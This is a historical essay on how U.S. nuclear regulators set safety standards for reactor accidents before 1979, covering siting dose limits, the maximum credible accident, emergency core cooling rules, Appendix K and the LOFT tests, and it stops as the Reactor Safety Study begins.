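# How the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Set Safety Standards for Reactor Accidents That Had Not Yet Happened

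## Reactor accidents and the legal standard of adequate protection

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear reactors and oversees their safety. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it can license a power plant only after finding that the plant will provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. Congress did not define that phrase, so the NRC and its predecessor until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), had to decide what it required of a reactor. For about 25 years they did so without having seen the accident they feared most, a meltdown at a large commercial plant. The first occurred in March 1979, when part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By then, regulators had long since written rules on where reactors could be built and how well their emergency cooling had to work, based on calculations, small experiments and engineering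 judgment.

### Heat that outlasts the chain reaction

A power reactor makes heat by fission. Uranium nuclei split and release neutrons, which split more nuclei. In the water-cooled designs that American utilities came to prefer, water flows through the core, where the fuel sits, and carries the heat away to make steam for a turbine. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons, but the fuel continues to produce heat. The fragments of the split nuclei, known as fission products, are mostly radioactive and release heat as they decay. Operators cannot stop this decay heat, which falls from roughly 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full thermal output in the first seconds after shutdown to about 1 percent a few hours later. For a plant that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, 1 percent is 30 megawatts.

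A reactor needs cooling long after it has stopped producing electricity. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, the NRC's historian, Walker (2000), writes that by the late 1960s the AEC worried most about a core meltdown after a loss of coolant. In such an accident, a large pipe breaks, the water escapes, and the emergency systems that should replace it also fail. The remaining water boils away and uncovers the fuel. Steam removes heat far less well than water does, so the fuel gets hotter, and the metal tubes around it swell and burst. The tubes are made of a zirconium alloy, which at high temperature takes oxygen out of steam and leaves hydrogen behind. This reaction gives off heat and runs faster as the metal gets hotter. Eventually the fuel melts and slumps to the bottom of the steel reactor vessel, which it may penetrate. The hydrogen can burn or explode if it mixes with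 air.

Three barriers stand between the fission products and the public. The first is the cladding, the zirconium tubes that hold in the gases and volatile elements that seep out of the fuel pellets, including radioactive iodine. The second is the cooling circuit, which catches whatever leaks from the cladding. The federal regulation *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* defines the circuit's pressure vessel, piping, pumps and valves as one boundary. The circuit also keeps the water in, so if it breaks, the plant loses both a barrier and its normal cooling. The third is the containment building, a large and often domed structure around the reactor, which holds the steam and radioactive gases that escape from a broken circuit. The *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which the AEC issued in 1971, include a group of criteria headed "Protection by Multiple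 Fission Product Barriers".

Engineers call this approach defense in depth. It uses several successive barriers and safety systems so that no single failure releases radioactivity. The AEC had described the idea to Congress in a March 1956 letter, which Hossein Nourbakhsh summarizes in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). Designers were to recognize every accident that could release dangerous amounts of radioactivity and make each one acceptably improbable. They were then to rely on containment and distance from population in case one happened anyway. The approach works best when the barriers fail for unrelated reasons, but in a meltdown the reasons may be related. The decay heat that destroys the cladding also threatens the reactor vessel, and hydrogen from the cladding threatens the containment.

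### What the Atomic Energy Act requires

The phrase "adequate protection" appears in section 182 of the Act, now the U.S. Code's *License applications* section. An applicant for a reactor license must supply technical specifications and any other information the Commission needs to find that the reactor "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public." Congress set no numerical limit or test for adequate protection, and left the AEC to decide what it meant in practice using its own technical expertise. After the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961), there was no doubt that the Commission had to make a positive finding before a reactor could operate.

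In its daily work the AEC used words other than "adequate protection". A utility needed a construction permit first and an operating license later, and it could get the permit without final technical data. For the permit, the AEC required only "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the plant at the proposed site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public". "Adequate protection" and "no undue risk" concern how safe the plant must be, while "reasonable assurance" concerns how sure the regulator must be of that safety. The phrases soon appeared together. In an early decision on a small reactor at Piqua, Ohio, an expert committee's conclusion that the plant would pose no undue risk appears next to a finding that the information supplied gave reasonable assurance.

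Later writers and lawmakers made the overlap explicit. Nourbakhsh treats "no undue risk" as equivalent to adequate protection. The NRC's *No Undue Risk*, a history of safety improvements at operating plants, attributes both phrases to the Act, although section 182 contains only one of them. Congress joined assurance to protection in a provision of the U.S. Code on temporary operating licenses. A federal appeals court held that the statutory standard requires reasonable assurance of protection, according to a summary of the decision in the Environmental Law Reporter (1976).

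Compliance with the regulations then also came to stand in for adequate protection. Under the current rule, which appears in the eCFR as *Issuance of operating license*, the Commission must find reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering the public and that it will comply with the regulations. The NRC repeated both requirements in Part 53 of the eCFR, its newest set of licensing rules. The two findings are formally separate, but in practice compliance provides much of the basis for the safety finding. A writer for the American Nuclear Society, the professional body of nuclear engineers, describes a presumption that a plant provides adequate protection if it meets the applicable requirements. The same writer notes that the Act, the NRC and the courts have never defined adequate protection concretely, and that the courts have deliberately left the agency to decide what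 it means case by case.

Each plant has its own licensing basis, made up of the rules that apply to it and its owner's written commitments, so requirements vary with the plant's age, site and design. The NRC staff defended this variety in *Foundation for the Adequacy of the Licensing Bases* (1991). They argued that the Act does not require absolute protection or zero risk, and that the agency can change a plant's requirements whenever new information reveals a significant danger.

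The standard is somewhat circular, in that a plant counts as adequately safe because it complies with the rules, and the rules count as adequate because the agency judged them so. Congress authorized the agency to make that judgment, so this is not an abuse, but it limits what compliance can prove. Meeting every rule shows that a plant can cope with the accidents the rule-writers had in mind, which before 1979 they had to imagine.

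### The AEC, the NRC and the advisory committee

The AEC, which made these judgments, had three jobs under the 1954 Act: running the nuclear weapons program, promoting private nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker calls these functions in many respects "inseparable and incompatible". The agency feared that an accident could destroy the young industry and that heavy regulation would keep private companies from investing at all.

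The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of part-time outside experts, provided some check on the AEC by reviewing each application independently of the agency's staff. Its first major dispute with the AEC concerned Fermi 1, a reactor that later had an accident. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build it at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Fermi 1 was to be a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more fuel than it consumes, and engineers had much less experience with breeders than with water-cooled designs. The ACRS reported that there was not enough information to assure that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The AEC's staff was more optimistic because the company had promised to run tests on the open questions. In August the commissioners granted the permit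 by three votes to one, inserting the word "conditional".

Commissioner Harold Vance explained that reasonable assurance might take some time to obtain and that waiting for it might delay a very important program. The majority thought the chances were very good that the questions would be resolved. By his account, the AEC did not yet have reasonable assurance when it allowed construction to begin. The second approval gave the AEC some protection, because the company still had to settle the safety questions before it could operate the plant, but by then the reactor would already be built.

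The AEC had also refused to give the state of Michigan a copy of the ACRS report. Congress responded in 1957 by making the ACRS a statutory body, ordering that its reports on license applications be public, and requiring public hearings on reactor applications. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because they were attached to the Price-Anderson Act, an accident insurance law that the industry badly wanted.

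Separating promotion from regulation took much longer. On October 11, 1974, President Gerald Ford signed the law that broke up the AEC (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025), and the NRC opened on January 19, 1975. Promotion and development went to a different agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory work, the ACRS, and the same undefined statutory phrase.

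### Expected disturbances, design-basis accidents and severe accidents

Regulators sort the things that can go wrong at a plant into three classes, which Nourbakhsh describes in the NRC's *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions* (2025). Anticipated operational occurrences are disturbances expected at least once in a plant's life, such as a turbine trip or a loss of grid power. The plant must come through them without fuel damage and return to operation. A design-basis accident is more serious and is not expected during the life of a given plant. Designers must still assume that one happens, such as a break in a main coolant pipe, and show that the safety systems can handle it. Limited fuel damage is acceptable in such an accident if the consequences outside the plant stay within set limits.

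In a severe accident, several things fail together, the core is badly damaged or melts, and in the worst case the containment also fails. Before 1979, regulators imposed few direct requirements for such an event. They concentrated on making it unlikely, and assumed that defense in depth had already made it so improbable that public safety did not depend on reducing its consequences.

In *No Undue Risk*, the NRC defines a beyond-design-basis accident as one that is possible but that designers did not fully consider because they judged it too unlikely. The AEC was therefore judging probabilities when it decided which accidents a plant had to withstand, but at the time it had no means of calculating them.

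### Two ways of reasoning about danger

The AEC used a deterministic method, in which it specified an accident and a set of pessimistic assumptions in advance and checked whether the plant could withstand them, without estimating how likely the accident was. In the alternative, probabilistic risk assessment, analysts list the possible accident sequences, estimate how often each would occur and what harm it would do, and add up the results.

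A traveler who must not miss a train can plan in two ways. He can assume the worst traffic jam he has ever met, add half an hour, and leave early enough to arrive even then. Or he can list the things that might make him late and estimate how often each happens. If a bad jam happens on one trip in 50 and a flat tire on one in 500, he will be late on about one trip in 45. The first method is simple and needs no statistics, but he will still miss the train if a flat tire takes three hours to repair. The second method accounts for the flat tire, but it depends on the accuracy of his estimates and omits anything he failed to think of.

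In the 1950s and 1960s the AEC had no such figures for reactors. It used pessimistic assumptions instead, so it never directly addressed how safe was safe enough or put a number on the risk it was accepting. According to Nourbakhsh, no method existed for quantitatively assessing water-cooled reactors until the NRC published its Reactor Safety Study in October 1975.

### The accident record before 1979

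Reactor accidents had already happened, but at reactors that differed from American commercial plants. In October 1957, the core of a reactor at Windscale in northwest England caught fire and released radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland, where the authorities banned the sale of milk. The reactor made plutonium for weapons. It had a graphite core, cooled by air blown through it and up a chimney, and it lacked the containment building that American power plants had. In January 1961, a power surge destroyed SL-1, a small experimental Army reactor in Idaho, and killed the three men working on it, after one of them pulled a control rod too far out by hand. SL-1 was cooled by water, but it was much smaller than a commercial plant, and its accident began with a sudden burst of fission, whereas the AEC worried mainly about a slow failure to remove decay heat.

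In October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of liquid sodium coolant in Fermi 1, and some of the fuel melted. No dangerous release reached the public. The ACRS had been right that engineers knew too little about the design, but the AEC could reply that the plant had contained the damage. Neither side learned much about what a molten core would do in a large water-cooled reactor.

The closest a large commercial plant had come to a severe accident was the fire at Browns Ferry, Alabama, in March 1975. A worker checking for air leaks with a lit candle set fire to a cable seal. The fire burned for more than seven hours and, by the NRC's account, nearly disabled the safety equipment of one of the two affected units, but the core survived. Several reactors of small or unusual design had been damaged by then, but no large commercial water-cooled reactor had had a severe accident.

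Years of trouble-free operation could not supply the missing evidence either, because new reactors kept getting larger. In the late 1960s vendors went from designs of 500 megawatts of electricity to 800 and then 1,000, while operating experience was still limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less. Walker counts 38 construction permits issued for plants larger than the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek station in New Jersey between 1963, when that station was ordered, and 1969, when it began operating.

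Even a long record without meltdowns at identical reactors would have left the meltdown rate uncertain. Engineers count experience in reactor-years, one reactor operating for one year. If a hundred identical reactors had each run for ten years, they would have accumulated 1,000 reactor-years. At a true rate of one meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing no meltdowns in that time would be about 90 percent. At ten times that rate, the chance would still be about 37 percent. The regulator could not confidently tell the two rates apart from a clean record, although the difference matters to people living near a plant.

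The AEC nonetheless had to decide applications. Waiting for accident statistics would have meant either halting the industry that Congress had told it to encourage or letting the accidents happen. Clifford Beck, the AEC's deputy director of regulation, told Congress in 1967 that no one really expected a reactor accident to release fission products into the environment, but that no one could say with full certainty that it would not happen. In 1956, the chairman of the ACRS, C. Rogers McCullough, had explained that with so little operating experience, the experts' finding in a licensing case that a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment."

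## Designing for a chosen worst accident: containment and emergency cooling, 1956 to 1974

In its 1956 letter to Congress, the AEC had counted on containment and distance to protect the public if prevention failed. To decide how much of each a plant needed, the agency had to estimate how much radioactivity might escape and how far it would travel.

The first published estimate appeared in 1957, while Congress was considering the Price-Anderson insurance bill. Analysts at Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated the effects of the worst accidents they thought possible at a typical reactor of 500 thermal megawatts. Their report, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, is usually called WASH-740. In the most severe case, the reactor suddenly lost its coolant, and both the emergency cooling and the containment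 failed. The analysts estimated that this could cause as many as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage, according to NRC historian Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021). The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* also lists 43,000 injuries.

The analysts meant these figures as upper bounds and chose pessimistic values for many of the factors behind them. They could not calculate the probability of such an accident, so they polled experts. Some refused to estimate something so uncertain. Others gave estimates, and the AEC settled on around one in a million per reactor-year, while conceding that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

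In 1964 the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for an update, which Wellock calls a major mistake. Reactors had grown and held more fission products, so the estimates rose to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal. The AEC hoped to put these numbers in context with a formal estimate of how likely such an accident was. A contractor, Planning Research Corporation, had little operating data and could show only that a major accident would happen no more often than once in 500 years of reactor operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 reactors would have two a year. A second estimate, which mixed judgment with failure data, ranged from one accident in 100 million reactor-years to one in 10 million billion. The regulatory staff considered both estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

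### The maximum credible accident

The AEC could therefore calculate the consequences of a disaster but not its likelihood. If it had required every site to be safe even in Brookhaven's worst case, it could hardly have approved a large reactor near the cities that would use the power. Instead, it asked applicants to plan for a less severe event, the "maximum credible accident".

*Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962), an AEC document better known as TID-14844, describes how engineers chose the worst accident. They evaluated each foreseeable accident at a plant, then postulated an accident whose hazard no other credible accident would exceed during the plant's life. For water-cooled reactors, this was usually the complete rupture of a major coolant pipe. In this scenario, the escaping water flashed into steam, the fuel melted,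 and some of the fission products entered the containment building. The fuel would melt only if the systems meant to flood or spray the core also failed or were inadequate.

Engineers who applied the new concept of a maximum credible accident assumed that the containment would stay intact and leak only slightly, whereas Brookhaven's analysts assumed in WASH-740 that it would fail. This is the most important difference between the two approaches, and the Environment & Society Portal obscures it by describing WASH-740 as a study of a maximum credible accident.

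The AEC built this accident into its siting rule, 10 CFR Part 100, in April 1962. The rule required an applicant to work out three distances from the reactor. The first was to the edge of the exclusion area, where the plant's owner controlled all activity and normally nobody could live. The second was to the outer edge of the surrounding low population zone, which had few enough residents that the authorities could evacuate or shelter them. The third was to the nearest town or city of more than about 25,000 people, and had to be at least one and a third times the second.

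Two dose limits determined the first two distances. A person standing on the exclusion boundary for the first two hours of the release could receive no more than 25 rem to the whole body and 300 rem to the thyroid from iodine. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for biological effect.) A person on the outer edge of the low population zone had to stay within the same limits for as long as the radioactive cloud took to pass.

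The thyroid had its own limit because the body concentrates iodine there. The 25 rem limit matched a once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose for radiation workers and was 50 times the 0.5 rem that the AEC then allowed a member of the public to receive each year from routine operations. Both limits were reference values for comparing sites, and the AEC stated that neither was an acceptable emergency dose for the public. The agency accepted such high numbers only because it believed the accident was extremely unlikely.

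The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) acknowledged in *AEC Approves Reactor Site Criteria Guides* (1962) that it had too little experience to write detailed standards. It called its siting rule an interim guide and wrote that the safeguards for novel reactors should "reflect the lack of certainty that only experience can provide." The draft rule had included a worked example in an appendix, but many commenters objected that the example's numbers would become requirements and favor distance over engineered safety equipment. The AEC removed the example from the rule and published the method separately as TID-14844.

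### From the core to the boundary fence

DiNunno and colleagues assumed that the accident would release all of the noble gases (such as xenon and krypton), half of the halogens (which include iodine), and 1 percent of the solids into the containment building. Together these made up about 15 percent of the radioactivity in the core's fission products. They also assumed that half of the released iodine would stick to surfaces inside the building, that the rest would stay in the air, and that the building would leak 0.1 percent of its contents a day.

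The table follows one isotope, iodine-131, through these steps for a reactor of 1,000 thermal megawatts that has run long enough for the isotope to reach a steady level.

| Stage | Assumption | Iodine-131 |
|---|---|---|
| In the core | 25,100 curies per megawatt | 25.1 million curies |
| Released into the building | 50 percent | 12.6 million curies |
| Still airborne | 50 percent of that | 6.3 million curies |
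| Leaked outside in two hours | 0.1 percent a day | about 520 curies |
| Inhaled one kilometer downwind | one part in four million | about 0.00013 curie |

The last step depends on the weather. The method assumes a light, steady wind of one meter per second and stable air that mixes slowly. The amount a person inhales directly under the center of the cloud is

inhaled activity = Q × R ÷ (π × u × σy × σz)

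Here Q is the activity that leaks out, R the breathing rate, u the wind speed, and σy and σz the sideways and vertical spread of the cloud. At one kilometer the spreads are about 50 and 9 meters. An active adult breathes about 2.5 cubic meters of air in two hours and so takes in 0.00013 curie, which gives the thyroid about 190 rem. Other iodine isotopes raise the total to roughly 350 rem, somewhat above the limit, so the boundary must be a little farther out. For this reactor, DiNunno and colleagues give distances of 0.67 mile for the exclusion area, 10.3 miles for the low population zone and 13.7 miles for the population center.

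They believed these distances were conservative and estimated by how much. Natural processes might remove more iodine from the air than they assumed, lowering the dose by a factor of 3 to 10 instead of 2. Water sprays and filters, which they left out of the calculation, could lower it by a further factor of 10 to 1,000. Pressure in the building would fall as steam condensed, so assuming a constant leak rate might overstate the dose by a factor of 5 to 10. Shifts in the wind over several days could reduce the dose by a factor of 2 to 50.

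They also listed conditions that would make the accident worse. The total release into the building could theoretically be six times as large, and the release of long-lived fission products 99 times as large. If the containment failed at the outset, the consequences would grow by "many orders of magnitude". The table puts 6.3 million curies of iodine-131 in the building's air, about 12,000 times what leaks out in the first two hours. An early breach could therefore cancel most of the safety margin in the other assumptions, and the method gave no way to judge how likely a breach was.

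The AEC added the population center distance partly because accidents worse than the supposed upper limit were conceivable, and because it might not be feasible to protect the people of a large city in time.

Past licensing decisions also shaped the calculation. DiNunno and colleagues presented the method as a reasonable procedure that gave distances roughly in line with existing practice. They tested it on 15 reactors that utilities and government agencies had proposed or already had permission to build. Four had smaller exclusion areas than the method required. Consolidated Edison's Indian Point plant near New York, for example, had 0.30 mile instead of 0.48. One of those four and one other reactor stood closer to a population center than the method allowed. The comparison showed that the AEC had been fairly consistent, but not that the distances were safe, since no accident had tested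 them.

The assumed release had been offered as a starting point, but regulators soon used it to set requirements for much of the plant as well as for siting. According to the NRC, they used releases of this type to set performance requirements for containment sprays and allowable leak rates, and to decide how much radiation the safety equipment and control rooms had to withstand.

### Larger reactors and the Ergen report

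The scheme depended on a containment that could survive a melted core. Experts were confident that the containments of the early, smaller reactors could do so. But decay heat rises with reactor power, and vendors did not enlarge containment buildings in proportion. In 1966, while reviewing construction permits for a General Electric reactor at Dresden, Illinois, and a Westinghouse reactor at Indian Point, experts recognized that molten fuel might burn through the reactor vessel and then through the concrete floor of the containment. They called this the "China syndrome", after a joke about where the fuel would end up. The fuel might also cause a steam explosion on contact with water, or release chemically explosive substances.

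In the siting calculation, engineers could assume a meltdown inside an intact containment building because they treated cooling and containment as independent. But if a meltdown could breach the building, losing the cooling might mean losing the containment too.

Some ACRS members wanted stronger containments and more varied safety systems. General Electric proposed instead to make the emergency cooling so redundant that the containment would never have to hold a molten core. One of its executives, Robert Richards, dismissed the AEC's "almost mystical belief" in containment. Clifford Beck of the AEC's regulatory staff answered that the company had failed to see the value of independent lines of defense that differed "in nature and in objective". A containment building, for example, can protect people even if every cooling pump fails, including the backups.

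The AEC set up a task force at the urging of the ACRS, under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and a former ACRS member. In October 1967 the task force reported that a meltdown was improbable and emergency cooling designs were reliable, but it acknowledged that if emergency cooling failed after a loss of coolant, the containment could fail as well. Walker considers this a milestone in reactor regulation, because the AEC could no longer treat containment as an independent last line of defense. Protection against a large release now depended on preventing a meltdown, and therefore on the emergency core cooling system (the pumps, tanks and pipes that refill the reactor after a leak).

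The AEC rejected General Electric's proposal to relax containment requirements, but it moved toward the company's view in its research, shifting money from the study of molten cores to tests of emergency cooling. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry organization, saw no need for research into extreme accidents because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur." The ACRS disagreed. In February 1968 it called for a vigorous program to understand large-scale melting and work on ways to cope with it. It argued that nobody could be absolutely certain about any aspect of safety, including the reliability of the pumps.

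### Design criteria and the single-failure rule

The new emphasis also changed the General Design Criteria, the AEC's basic engineering requirements for nuclear plants. The first draft, in 1965, contained about two dozen criteria, including one that required the containment to survive even a complete failure of the emergency cooling. By 1967, Wellock writes, the draft had grown to 70 criteria, and the AEC had softened the containment requirement to a "substantial margin" for such a failure. In return, the AEC required more of the cooling systems, chiefly through the single-failure rule.

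Under this rule, a designer assumes that the accident happens and that one component then fails in the most damaging way. The safety system must still do its job. If one pump is enough to cool the core, the plant needs at least two. Damage that follows from the first failure counts as part of it, so a burst pipe that floods a switchboard is a single failure. The 1965 draft applied the rule to the systems that detect trouble and shut down the reactor. In 1967 the AEC extended it to electric power, the removal of decay heat, and the cooling of the core and containment.

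The final criteria, issued by the AEC in 1971, call for "abundant emergency core cooling". The system must work despite a single failure, whether the plant has only outside power or only its own generators. It must prevent fuel damage that would block further cooling, and keep the reaction between the cladding and steam negligible.

Under the single-failure rule, regulators did not have to estimate how often a pump breaks, but the rule could make a pair of pumps look safer than it was. Suppose each pump fails once in 100 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 demands. If a shared defect also disables both pumps once in 1,000 demands, the system fails about once in 900, and a third identical pump would hardly help. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a shared defect a common-cause failure. The AEC addressed it by requiring separation, independence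 and, where practical, different types of equipment in the protection system. These requirements make common-cause failures less likely, but regulators cannot show by counting pumps that such failures have been eliminated.

### The Idaho tests

The AEC now relied heavily on equipment that nobody had tested under realistic accident conditions. Since the early 1960s it had planned to build the Loss of Fluid Test facility (LOFT), an experimental reactor in Idaho from which researchers could deliberately drain the coolant. Poor management, a design change and funding cuts repeatedly delayed the project. Walker reports that the AEC diverted money from LOFT and other safety research to breeder reactors, over the protests of the ACRS and the regulatory staff.

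In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary "semiscale" tests to help design LOFT. They heated a simulated core electrically, let the water escape through a break, and injected emergency coolant. The core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. The escaping water created high steam pressure in the vessel, which kept the emergency coolant away from the core. About 90 percent of the emergency coolant flowed out through the same break.

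The tests revealed an important effect that analysts had not foreseen, but they could not show that a real system would fail, because the apparatus differed from a power reactor in size, shape and flow paths. The AEC relied on calculation to predict how an accident would unfold, so an unexpected result from even a crude experiment weakened the case for every plant it had approved on such calculations.

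The AEC tried to settle the problem quickly and quietly. Harold Price, the director of regulation, gave a task force one month to write a paper, and the agency withheld the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee. The AEC was under pressure to speed up licensing, and its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder program. In June 1971, before the task force had finished its study, the AEC published interim criteria for emergency cooling. The criteria in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate, and some utilities faced having to reduce power. Price told reporters that the AEC could not "guarantee absolute safety" but that he was confident the systems would keep core temperatures under control.

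### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

News of the tests soon got out. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, called the interim criteria "operationally vague and meaningless." Critics demanded a halt to licensing and the closure of the 11 plants then operating. Opponents were already raising the issue in hearings on individual plants, so the AEC held one national hearing on the cooling criteria. It opened in January 1972 and continued into 1973, and its transcript ran to more than 20,000 pages.

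Henry Kendall, a physicist, and Daniel Ford, both of the Union of Concerned Scientists, led the technical case for a coalition of citizen groups. They argued that the AEC was relying on computer models that nobody had checked against a realistic test. They warned that emergency water might escape before it reached the core, as it had in tests in Idaho. Hot fuel rods could also swell and burst, narrowing the channels the water had to pass through, and cladding that had absorbed oxygen at high temperature might become brittle and shatter when cold water hit it. The law required the AEC to find reasonable assurance that the plants were safe, so the critics did not have to prove that a system would fail.

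The AEC's regulatory staff and the manufacturers replied that the Idaho apparatus was a poor model of a reactor and that critics were exaggerating its results. They argued that their calculations assumed a very unlikely event, the sudden and complete break of one of the largest pipes, and then made pessimistic assumptions about what followed. They believed that margins at each step could compensate for gaps in knowledge. The manufacturers thought the interim criteria were already too strict.

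Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar of the AEC's regulatory staff doubted that the computer models were good enough to support licensing, and scientists at the agency's national laboratories shared some of the critics' reservations. Opponents accused the agency of stifling a staff witness who disagreed with its position. According to the NRC's later history, press reports alleged that the AEC had harassed employees who wanted stricter standards and had stopped research that cast doubt on emergency cooling. The history does not settle whether the AEC interfered, but it confirms that safety research competed for money with more popular development programs and that the staff lacked important data when it wrote the criteria.

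The critics were right that the AEC had no adequate experimental proof that emergency cooling would work. But with the data then available, neither side could show whether it would fail in a full-sized reactor. The commissioners had to decide how pessimistic their assumptions should be to make up for the missing tests.

### The limits of section 50.46 and the assumptions of Appendix K

They announced their decision at the end of December 1973, and the rule, 10 CFR 50.46, appeared in January 1974. It required each utility to calculate how its emergency cooling would perform after pipe breaks of various sizes and places, up to a complete break of the largest coolant pipe. The results had to meet these limits:

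- The cladding could get no hotter than 2,200°F. The interim limit had been 2,300°F.
- Oxidation could consume no more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point.
- The reaction with steam could produce no more than 1 percent of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.

The core also had to keep a shape that allowed water to cool it, and the plant had to be able to remove decay heat for as long as necessary.

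The temperature and oxidation limits were both meant to keep the cladding from becoming brittle. Zirconium alloy melts at well over 3,000°F, but it loses its toughness much earlier as it absorbs oxygen. Experiments at Oak Ridge showed that cladding oxidized at higher temperatures was more brittle than the amount of oxidation alone would suggest, so a limit on oxidation was not enough. The temperature limit also kept the cladding's reaction with steam from running out of control.

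An analyst with optimistic assumptions could show that almost any design met the limits, so the AEC set rules for the calculation in Appendix K. Analysts had to assume the reactor started at 102 percent of its licensed power, to allow for errors in measuring it, and add 20 percent to the decay heat given by a 1971 industry standard. Together the two adjustments raised the decay heat in the calculation by about 22 percent, for example from 30 megawatts to nearly 37.

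Other requirements dealt with disputed physics. If a pipe leading into the reactor broke, analysts had to assume that all the emergency water injected while steam could still sweep it out of the break was lost, as most of it had been in the Idaho tests. They could not assume that fuel rods that had overheated early in the accident would become wet again and cool efficiently while the reactor was still emptying. When water later rose through the core at less than an inch per second, they could count only on steam to cool the rods. They also had to assume the most damaging single failure in the emergency cooling equipment.

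The rule forced some manufacturers to redesign their fuel assemblies, and Consolidated Edison closed Indian Point 1 rather than modify it extensively. Utilities could now demonstrate compliance by a method that regulators could check. However, a result of 2,150°F under Appendix K was not a prediction that the cladding would reach that temperature, and analysts needed a better experiment to learn how far the result was from the actual temperature.

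### LOFT and the 1988 amendment

LOFT was a working nuclear reactor of 50 thermal megawatts, with a core about five and a half feet long. In December 1978, nearly five years after the rule appeared, researchers there simulated a large pipe break with the nuclear core in place for the first time. The hottest cladding they measured reached about 960°F. In a second test in May 1979, at higher power, it reached just under 1,200°F. Water had flowed back through the core within seconds of the break and cooled the rods before the emergency system refilled the vessel. Appendix K did not allow analysts to count this kind of early cooling.

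This cooling effect depended on how the accident unfolded. In 1982 researchers made the main coolant pumps slow down much faster, and the early cooling did not occur. The cladding reached nearly 1,500°F, about 700°F below the limit. Some researchers also suspected that the temperature sensors attached to the rods had helped cool them. LOFT was far smaller than commercial reactors, so engineers still needed computer models to apply its results to them. But they could now compare those models with measurements from a real nuclear core.

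These results and other large experiments showed that Appendix K generally overstated cladding temperatures by a wide margin. This restricted reactor power and the arrangement of fuel, and it gave engineers a distorted picture of how an accident would develop. In September 1988 the NRC amended the rule to let utilities use realistic models, provided that they identified the uncertainties and showed with high probability that the plant would stay within the limits. In its guidance, the NRC accepted a probability of 95 percent. For example, if a realistic model gives 1,600°F and the analysis of its errors adds 300°F, the utility compares 1,900°F with the 2,200°F limit. That limit stayed in place, and utilities could continue to use Appendix K.

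LOFT showed that the AEC was right on the narrow question of whether emergency water could cool a core after a large pipe break, but the agency had licensed plants for years before it had that evidence. The critics were also right to demand the tests, because without them it would not have been clear that the systems were safe or that the rule was stricter than necessary.

### "Credible" as a judgment of probability

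The case for designing against a chosen worst accident is partly that the alternatives were weak. Regulators had almost no serious reactor accidents to learn from, as McCullough, Mills and Teller noted in an early paper, and attempts to calculate the risk for the 1965 update had produced answers that differed by many orders of magnitude. With a fixed accident and fixed assumptions, a reviewer could check whether a tank held enough water or a building could withstand the pressure. DiNunno and colleagues also found that searching for the worst accident often revealed ways to guard against particular failures.

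F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear safety expert, objected in 1967 that the choice of accidents was arbitrary. When the AEC called a pipe break credible but a pipe break followed by containment failure incredible, it was judging the second too improbable to matter without saying how improbable an accident had to be before it could be ignored. Farmer proposed that regulators consider a range of accidents, estimate the probability and consequences of each, and demand a lower probability where the consequences were greater. General Electric, which had commercial reasons for favoring the use of probability, also pointed out that the AEC's list of accidents left out small mishaps that could grow into serious ones, as a small leak did in 1979.

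The AEC sometimes gave a numerical meaning to "credible." In the early 1970s it excluded the most severe accidents from its environmental reviews because it considered them not credible, judging their probability to be about one in 100 million. The newly created Environmental Protection Agency pressed it to support such claims with more than judgment. Operating experience could not provide that support, because a hundred reactors would have to run for a million years to accumulate 100 million reactor-years.

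Farmer's objection to how the AEC chose its accidents is persuasive. It is weaker against the pessimistic calculations that followed, which held up well where LOFT tested them. But pessimistic assumptions about the listed accidents gave no assurance about accidents the AEC had left out. The siting calculation omitted a breach of the containment, and the danger from a breach far exceeded the calculation's margins. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, doubted that Farmer's method was ready to replace the existing one. Analysts could not yet be sure that they had considered every way a plant might fail, that their models matched real failures, or that they had enough data on how often components broke. In March 1972, two months after the cooling hearings opened, he met Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to discuss whether someone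 should try it anyway.

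## The Reactor Safety Study: estimating the frequency of a meltdown, 1972 to 1979

Rasmussen proposed to find out how often a reactor's parts failed and to calculate the chance of a meltdown from those rates. Hanauer was persuaded but uneasy. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he wondered, according to Wellock. Engineers had been trying unsuccessfully to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster for almost twenty years.

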